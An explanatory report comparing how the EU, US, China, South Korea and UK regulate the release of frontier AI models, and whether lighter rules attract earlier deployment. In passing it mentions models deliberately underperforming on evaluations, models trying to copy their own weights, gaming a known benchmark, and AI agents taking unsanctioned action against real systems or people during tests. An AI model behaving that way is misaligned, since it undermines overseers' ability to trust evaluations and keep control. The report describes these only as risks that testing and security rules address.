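# Frontier AI release rules across countries, and whether lighter rules attract deployment

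## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024, the European Union and several US states have passed laws on what developers must do before releasing such a model and what they must report afterwards. Other governments rely on voluntary arrangements or older law. Companies and commentators often argue that places with lighter rules get new models sooner, or get more complete versions of them. This argument is hard to test because people mean several different things by it, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

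Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and for a while it was the most capable model on the market. Americans could use it in a web app on the first day, but people in the EU waited 71 days, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of launches by four large developers. European programmers, however, could connect their own software to the model on the same day as Americans.

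The EU's AI Act is unlikely to have caused the 71-day delay, since its duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. Data protection law is a more plausible cause, because a consumer app collects conversations from private individuals. But the UK has broadly similar data protection law, and GovAI found that the UK never waited for a top-ranked model. If data protection was the cause, the way EU regulators enforced and explained the law probably mattered more than its wording. A delay may also occur because a developer is short of computing power or its product does not yet support enough languages.

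The best evidence would be a regulator's letter or a company's account from the time, together with a gap that closes when the legal obstacle is removed and nothing else changes. Companies' later statements are weaker evidence, because a company that dislikes a law benefits from blaming it. Euronews (2026) reported that companies most often blame three EU laws for late launches: the AI Act, the data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. These laws have different purposes, and repealing one would leave the others in place. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed regulation for the absence of OpenAI's video generator Sora from the EU and the UK, but the AI Act does not apply in the UK.

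The obstacle can also come from the exporting country. In June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Relaxing European law would not have restored access to those models.

### Four forms of release

In a web or phone app, the developer deals directly with the public and stores their conversations, so data protection and consumer law apply fully to the developer.

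An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The developer's customer is then usually a business that builds its own product and takes on much of the responsibility towards its users. Because of that difference, the Claude 3 Opus pattern, in which the API arrived on time and the app arrived late, looks like the effect of a law about consumers' data.

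Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. These developers cannot recall the copies, and they can block users in a particular country only through licence terms and download blocks, which are easy to get around. An order to withdraw a dangerous model therefore achieves little once the weights are public, so rules that apply before release matter more.

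Under trusted access, only selected organisations get the model. GovAI lists Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples from 2026. A country could receive every public model on the day it is released and still have no hospital or bank on the trusted-access list.

The AI Act mostly ignores these distinctions. Its duties begin when a developer first makes a model available on the EU market, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list APIs, downloads, web chatbots, phone apps and copies on a customer's own machines as examples. The list sets no minimum number of customers, so trusted access for a single European bank would probably count. The Act's model-level duties also cannot easily explain a gap between an API and a web app, because the API launch alone triggers them.

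Under California's law, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws). This matters for trusted access because giving a model to a testing laboratory is not deployment, while giving it to a bank that wants to find vulnerabilities in its own software seems to be.

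### Five meanings of "attracting deployment"

Deployment here means that people in a given country can actually use a model. Lighter rules might attract it in any of these senses:

- Earlier launch. The measure is the launch gap, the time between a model's release in its first market and its release in another. Gaps that shrink after a country relaxes or clarifies a rule count in favour, especially if they persist in similar countries that did not. Same-day launches under strict and light regimes count against. A model that never arrives has no gap in days, so it needs a separate tally.
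- Launch with all features. A model can arrive on time without its voice mode or image tools, and a comparison of dates will miss this. GovAI found that image, audio and live video seem to meet greater barriers than text. Features that are missing only where a particular law applies would support the claim. If they are also missing in lightly regulated countries, language support or cost is the likelier reason.
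- More use. Here the evidence is the share of people and firms using the models, before and after a change in the rules, against comparable countries. A country can be first in the queue and still use AI very little. If use follows income and schooling whatever the rules, that counts against.
- Trials of riskier products. On the testing-ground argument, a permissive country lets companies try products on its residents while others share the lessons. The telling observation would be a product with known hazards that a company offers only where testing duties or liability are light, and later sells elsewhere in a safer version. The same version on sale everywhere at once would count against.
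- Location of companies or computing. Offices and data centres that move after a legal change, and would not have moved for cheap power or a tax break, count in favour. Announcements need careful reading. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, who compare national AI policies in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), warn that a local cloud region (a group of data centres that rents out ordinary computing) is no sign of a large cluster of AI chips.

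Politicians tend to run the first and the last of these together. They are nearly independent, because of where the laws apply.

### Where the laws apply

Most of these rules apply to a company because of where it offers a model. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Dubai would still have these duties, and could avoid them for a given model only by keeping that model out of the EU.

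Even keeping a model off the EU market takes some effort. Suppose a US developer sells a model only to a US software firm, which builds it into a product for German customers. The European Commission treats the developer as having placed the model on the EU market unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use there. If the developer has excluded it, the software firm takes over the developer's duties. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points to separate Commission guidance on high-risk AI systems that addresses the limits of relying on terms of use alone.

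In the text published by the New York State Senate, New York's RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A developer could therefore close its New York office and still be covered because it has users there. California's SB 53 has no clause on territory. It applies to a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so the general law on jurisdiction determines whether it reaches a company with no presence in California.

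Release rules give a company a reason to withhold or delay a model in a strict market, but only a weak reason to move its staff. A strict market's rules also limit what a lenient country can offer. A developer that intends to sell in the EU must do the EU's risk assessment once, whatever other countries require, so the lenient country's lighter rules save it only the work of meeting additional local requirements.

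### Before release and after harm

Developers must meet some duties before they can lawfully release a model, so the work can delay the launch. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before it goes on the market, according to a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. California requires a published report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, which a developer can satisfy on the day of launch if it has already done the assessments.

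Under liability rules, a developer can launch without waiting for approval, but a court may later order it to compensate people its product harms. The expected cost depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be and how often victims win in court. A developer that is unsure of its product may therefore stay out of a country with heavy liability.

The frontier laws contain very little of this second kind. In California only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, New York's act creates no private right to sue, and the Commission's guidelines do not cover liability law, so an injured resident has to rely on other law. A country's rules can therefore be light before release and heavy after harm, or the reverse, and "lighter regime" means little unless it is clear which stage is meant. Differences in legal force make countries harder still to rank. Prabhakar and colleagues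 score policies only as written, and note that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute yet carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

### Which models the laws cover

Legislators needed a test that a developer could apply before training ends, and they settled on computing power. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the laws count the total spent on training. (CSIS glosses the term as operations per second, which would be a speed.)

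The EU has two thresholds for training compute. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its developer must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but these duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That power matters for distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, because the compute used to train the large model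 does not count towards the small one's total.

California and New York set a single, much higher compute threshold of 10^26 operations and add a revenue test. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. For many language models, it is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to learn from it. The second way is to multiply the number of chips by their running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. Three hypothetical examples show how the laws classify models.

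Wren, a model developed by a start-up, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Heron has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer earns $2 billion a year.

A company with $300 million in revenue trained Albatross on 25,000 chips for 100 days. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, this took 25,000 × 8,640,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 8.5 × 10^25 operations. Another 40 days of reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) on the same chips added 3.4 × 10^25, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

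| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 7.2 × 10^23 | General-purpose; basic duties | Not covered |
| Heron | 1.2 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk; full duties | Not covered, despite the revenue |
| Albatross | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk; full duties | Covered, in the lesser tier |

If Wren's developer publishes the weights under a genuinely free licence, the EU's documentation duties no longer apply, but the copyright policy and data summary are still required. Heron is close enough to the threshold that the estimate could determine which side it falls on. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so an honest estimate of 0.95 × 10^25 would be acceptable and would put Heron below the threshold.

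Albatross crosses the American threshold only because both states count later training as well as the first training run. Its developer must publish a basic report with each release and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses for those duties cover only large frontier developers. If the developer's revenue passes $500 million in a calendar year, the full set of duties applies from the next year.

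Heron's position is common among models somewhat behind the frontier, and it is the main reason the EU's rules cover more models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to raising the figure. The European Commission's *Article 51* still had the 10^25 threshold as of 27 July 2026.

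Summaries disagree on start dates, so the dates need checking against the statutes. The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Some summaries give 2027, probably because state agencies must publish annual reports under the law from that year.

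New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under amendments the governor signed this year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, so older summaries may be wrong about both who is covered and when the act takes effect.

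## Steps the law requires before release

A law can require developers to test a model before releasing it, or to wait until an authority approves the release. The EU and South Korea require developers to test their models and record the results, but let them decide whether to launch. China has a filing system that works much like approval, but it applies to services offered to the public, such as chatbots, and the tests mostly concern the content of their answers.

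Suppose the developer of Albatross, the largest of the three hypothetical models above, wants to offer it in the EU, China and South Korea, both as a chatbot and through an API. Albatross falls under all three regimes.

### The EU: notification and the safety framework

At the assumed rate of computing, Albatross passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the twelfth day of training. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. A company that has booked 25,000 chips for 100 days knows before training starts that its model will meet the threshold.

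As CSIS notes, the Act sets out its four duties for models above the threshold in broad terms. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the chapter, and developers that sign it commit to the steps described here.

The developer first writes a safety framework, which explains how it will judge and control severe risks. In it, the developer defines measurable capability tiers for each main risk and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The developer also estimates when its models will reach a tier that none of them has reached yet.

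The developer must approve the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If Albatross's developer notified the Commission as late as day 26 of the 140-day training run, the framework would be due by day 54, almost three months before training ended. The deadline is therefore unlikely to delay a launch.

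### Evaluation and risk assessment

During training, signatories run light, mostly automated tests at points they have chosen in advance, for example after a given amount of computing. The full assessment must be complete before the model goes on the market. It always covers four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
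- manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

The developer must also look for risks of similar weight, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each one, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence from outside the model, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity.

The Code covers testing in some detail because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the finished chatbot refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns very little about whether the model could write one. Evaluators should therefore have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to bring out its abilities, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They then test the safeguards separately, including against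 people trying to break them.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. Those four weeks are probably the largest delay the Code can add after training, although developers may reuse earlier results that still hold. A company that would run the same tests anyway has no reason to delay its European launch, but one that would otherwise launch after a week of testing has a reason to release the model in Europe about three weeks later than elsewhere.

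### When the developer needs an outside evaluator

The Code, unlike the AI Act, requires outside evaluation in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluator must be financially and operationally independent of the developer, have expertise in the risk concerned and keep confidential information secure. The developer must give the evaluator adequate access, information and time.

The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which the developer must justify separately for each risk. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards well, which in practice rules out a competitor's closed model.

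The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Third, the developer knows of no other change likely to raise the risk. A small, cheap version of Albatross would probably qualify once Albatross had been through the process. If Albatross is better than its predecessors at finding software vulnerabilities, the exception would not apply to Albatross for cyberattacks.

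The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also treat the lack of an outside evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), very few people are qualified to assess frontier models.

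Industry objected that the requirement went beyond the Act, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text is a compromise in which outsiders do some of the testing, but the developer chooses them and draws the conclusion.

### The decision to launch, safeguards and security

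A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under the criteria in its own framework, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Suitable safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring requests, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving vetted users access first.

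This rule is stricter than a duty to publish test results, because a signatory that releases a model it considers too dangerous breaks its commitment. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be above what the model can do, but the developer decides how much danger is too much. Two signatories with equally capable models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both comply.

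The developer must also protect the weights from theft. At a minimum, its security must withstand outside criminals and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself. The Code describes the outside criminals as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed measures include encrypting the weights, limiting the number of people with access and checking staff backgrounds.

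The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. It also ends when the developer publishes the weights. Otherwise, the security measures are permanent changes to how a company runs its offices and data centres.

### The report to the AI Office

The developer sets out the results in a Model Report. In it, the developer must justify the decision to launch and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also include the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail.

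The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately supplies an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. People in the EU could be using Albatross for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results. The Code does not require the developer to wait for the AI Office to reply or approve the release.

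The Code could also delay changes made after release, so a feature might reach Europe late even if the model itself arrived on time. Giving Albatross new tools, or letting it use much more computing power per answer, may materially change its risks. If it does, the developer must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

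### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list.

A company that does not sign still has the Act's four duties. Article 55, which METR quotes, requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not define "adequate". Meta could argue, for instance, that thorough testing by its own staff is enough, because the Act does not require an outside evaluator. Meta would not know whether the Commission agreed until it had reviewed the case. Christoph adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories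 can expect more requests for information and must answer them in more detail. Signing brings more trust from the Commission but does not conclusively prove compliance.

The safety chapter may also apply to more companies than its drafters expected. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs explain that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 developers, and that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Albatross's developer, the kind of company they had less in mind, is large enough to train such a model but may not have a big safety department, so the fixed cost of compliance is a heavier burden for it than for Google.

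Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Albatross's developer, 3% of its $300 million in revenue would be $9 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. These powers let the AI Office act against a particular model, but they do not require every model to wait before release.

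### China: assessment and filing of public services

In China, the duty depends on what a service does, regardless of the computing power behind it. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and a filing. This includes ordinary public chatbots. The main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023.

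Albatross's developer would need to make two filings for its chatbot. It would file the algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The process is easier for businesses that build on a model already on file. If an app only calls such a model through an API, its provider registers the app with the local office.

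The assessment focuses on content. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the method in a 2024 document, TC260-003, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. The provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a further test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

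These tests could delay a frontier model that is safe by the EU's criteria. A developer that has trained its model to discuss Chinese politics freely would have to retrain it or filter its answers. A model that could help an expert design a pathogen might still pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable.

Filing in China (*bei'an*, "putting on record") is in practice closer to approval than notification, because a live app must display the filing or registration number of the service it uses, and the regulator issues that number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of February the totals were 796 and 481, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced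 registered generative AI service information*, so an average of about 56 new filings were completed each month.

The pace shows that the system handles a large volume, but not how long a company waits. The CAC's notice gives no submission dates or number of refusals, and a two-month wait and a ten-month wait could produce the same monthly total. Most of the services are probably far from the frontier, so the averages may be of little use to a company like Albatross's developer. Foreign companies can complete the process. Apple had done so for its AI service on tablets and laptops by early November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

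The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that serves only users abroad does not need to file under them. Publishing weights also seems not to require filing, because a downloadable file is not in itself a service to the public. However, anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights in China must file. A Chinese developer could therefore release its weights worldwide while its own chatbot was still waiting for a filing number in China.

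### China's rules of 2026 and frontier risks

China added a binding duty this year for services that imitate human companions. Providers must assess safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The second report is unusual because it is triggered by growth in the number of users. One such service completed filing in September or October.

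China has so far relied mainly on guidance and voluntary tests for the risks at the centre of the EU's Code, such as biological weapons and loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and misuse of open-source models in the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that a third version followed in September 2026 and that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and biological risks. A state-backed testing body has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July on another state-led benchmark, which covers concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

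None of this obliges a developer to test for such dangers before release. China did add an AI provision to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new binding duties for developers. The lack of a testing requirement may matter more in China than elsewhere. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* observed that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If that is right, they will do little testing that the law does not require. The Asia Society also judged that Chinese regulators were still focused on content and proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support. The regulator's warning in September suggests this may already be changing.

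On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that the government was speeding up work on AI law, with safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reported that the plans include transition periods and supervised trials for companies, and that developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The announcement is a statement of intent and leaves open whether developers would need approval for the model itself. Open weights are the hardest part to regulate, because Chinese companies have gained many users abroad by giving their models away. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quotes policy analysts who think the rules could change soon.

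### South Korea: duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets safety duties for "high-performance" AI. Articles 33 to 35 set duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in health care. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both categories. A hospital product built on Albatross might therefore have to meet both sets of duties.

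The threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 FLOP, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Albatross passes it about 117 days into training, during reinforcement learning. Heron, the middle-sized hypothetical model, stays well below it.

Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle, to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It does not require an outside evaluator, and the developer does not have to wait for the ministry's consent. Korea's requirements are similar to the EU's but much less detailed.

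The penalties are also far smaller. AlgeriaTech gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for each violation. It and the law firm Cooley, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), list violations including failing to appoint a representative in the country, refusing an inspection and ignoring a corrective order. Neither lists a poor risk assessment, so the ministry could apparently fine a developer for one only if the developer disobeyed an order to correct it. No frontier developer would stay out of South Korea over $20,000, but the ministry's power to suspend a service is a more serious threat.

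The Ministry of Science and ICT is using these powers sparingly for now. In November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year for fines in its release on the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. But it refused to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

Sources disagree on whether the grace period covers investigations as well as fines. AlgeriaTech says that only fines are on hold and that investigations can continue. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations too, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human rights violations, and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim also includes investigations in the grace period. Both accounts could be right if the ministry can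 still investigate but is generally choosing not to. AlgeriaTech says the pause on fines ends on 22 January 2027, but the grace period is set at "at least one year", so that is the earliest it could end. Until then, a developer that launches in South Korea without a proper assessment faces little legal risk unless serious harm results.

### The three regimes compared

| Regime | Kind of duty | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
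|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory of the Code | Test and report | The developer, and an outside evaluator unless an exception applies | The AI Office | The developer, which must hold back a model it judges too risky; the AI Office can order restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU, non-signatory | Test and prove compliance by other means | The developer; the Act does not require an outsider | The Commission | The AI Office, with the same powers |
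| China, public service | Approval in practice | The provider | The CAC's central and provincial offices | The CAC, by not completing the filing |
| China, weights only | Apparently none under the filing rules | The developer, if it chooses | Whoever the developer chooses | Nobody, under the filing rules |
| South Korea, above 10^26 FLOP | Test and report | The developer | The Ministry of Science and ICT | No approval step; the ministry can suspend a service it considers unsafe |

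## Voluntary government testing before release

The United States and the United Kingdom have government teams that test frontier models before release, but neither country has a national law that requires developers to allow this. The frontier AI laws in California and New York mainly cover what developers publish and report. Government testing is therefore voluntary, and a developer's willingness to agree to it depends on what it gains and what the government could do if it refused.

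### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed intelligence officials and the cybersecurity industry. NOTUS reported that the administration changed its tone on AI safety after that release.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

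The developer of Albatross can calculate whether the model meets the compute thresholds in the EU and California, but it has to ask the government whether the model meets this one, because the benchmark is classified. The framework should let it ask while the model is still in development. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The EU's Code would require its developer to assess the pathogen risk.

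The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the order's examples of infrastructure are American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Government involvement could therefore direct early access towards US organisations, whatever the rules in other countries.

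The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. Suppose Albatross finishes training on day 140 and the government gets access immediately. Trusted partners could have it by day 170 and the public some weeks later. The government access period adds at most 30 days, and nothing if the developer would have spent that month on its own tests anyway. The four weeks of testing under the EU's Code could fit into the same month. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period.

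The order sets no pass mark and does not require a developer to wait for the government's verdict. It also rules out using the section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". However, it does not remove powers officials have under other laws, and a later president could replace the order.

Some officials had wanted more than voluntary testing. Before the May draft, they had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The FDA must approve new drugs before they are sold. Roll Call (2026) reported that the administration considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. An earlier version of the order would have kept participation voluntary but given the government 90 days for testing before release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies feared this would delay products or stop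 them from sharing models with allied countries' testers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, secured both the shorter period and voluntary participation, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

### What followed the order

The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On 4 August, the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

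There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. The case for secrecy is weaker for the rest of the framework, such as how a company applies and who can become a trusted partner, and the order does not require it. The companies present in August can plan around those terms, while a smaller developer like Albatross's may have to guess them. Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that the government could be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

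On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a separate two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
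- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

None of the four layers is a government test. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

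### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was testing models before the order, under agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026 and that the two older agreements were "renegotiated". Meta was not among the five.

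CAISI's tests focus on risks to national security and public safety, so they cover more than the order's cyber benchmark. The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing after release matters because users find ways around safeguards that looked sound beforehand.

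The Congressional Research Service also notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer has ever launched a model against CAISI's advice. A company's statement that CAISI tested its model before release is evidence that the company gave CAISI access, but not that the model did well.

The order gives the NSA the main role in deciding which models are covered, while NIST is only one of the bodies the agencies must consult. A developer may therefore deal with CAISI under its own agreement and with the NSA under the new framework.

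### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold up. Its methods include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and human uplift studies, which measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Uplift studies measure danger more directly than exam scores do, because a model may answer difficult biology questions and still give a trained biologist little help.

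The institute tests models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate and cannot compel a developer to change a model, according to the working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It can publish its findings, and in July 2026 it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during capability tests. Publication can embarrass a developer, but one that expects a bad report could decline to submit its next model.

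The US order may also affect when the British institute gets access, depending on whether an allied government's testers count as "trusted partners", a term the order does not define. If they do, the institute could receive a covered model up to 30 days after the US government does, leaving it less time before the public launch. If they do not, a developer could give both governments the model on the same day.

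The Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. When Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset on 30 July 2026, the UK had no binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. They listed draft bills that would create such a requirement in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, but listed none for the UK. The UK therefore has light rules before release, even though it has one of the most active government testers.

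### Guidance in Asia and draft laws elsewhere

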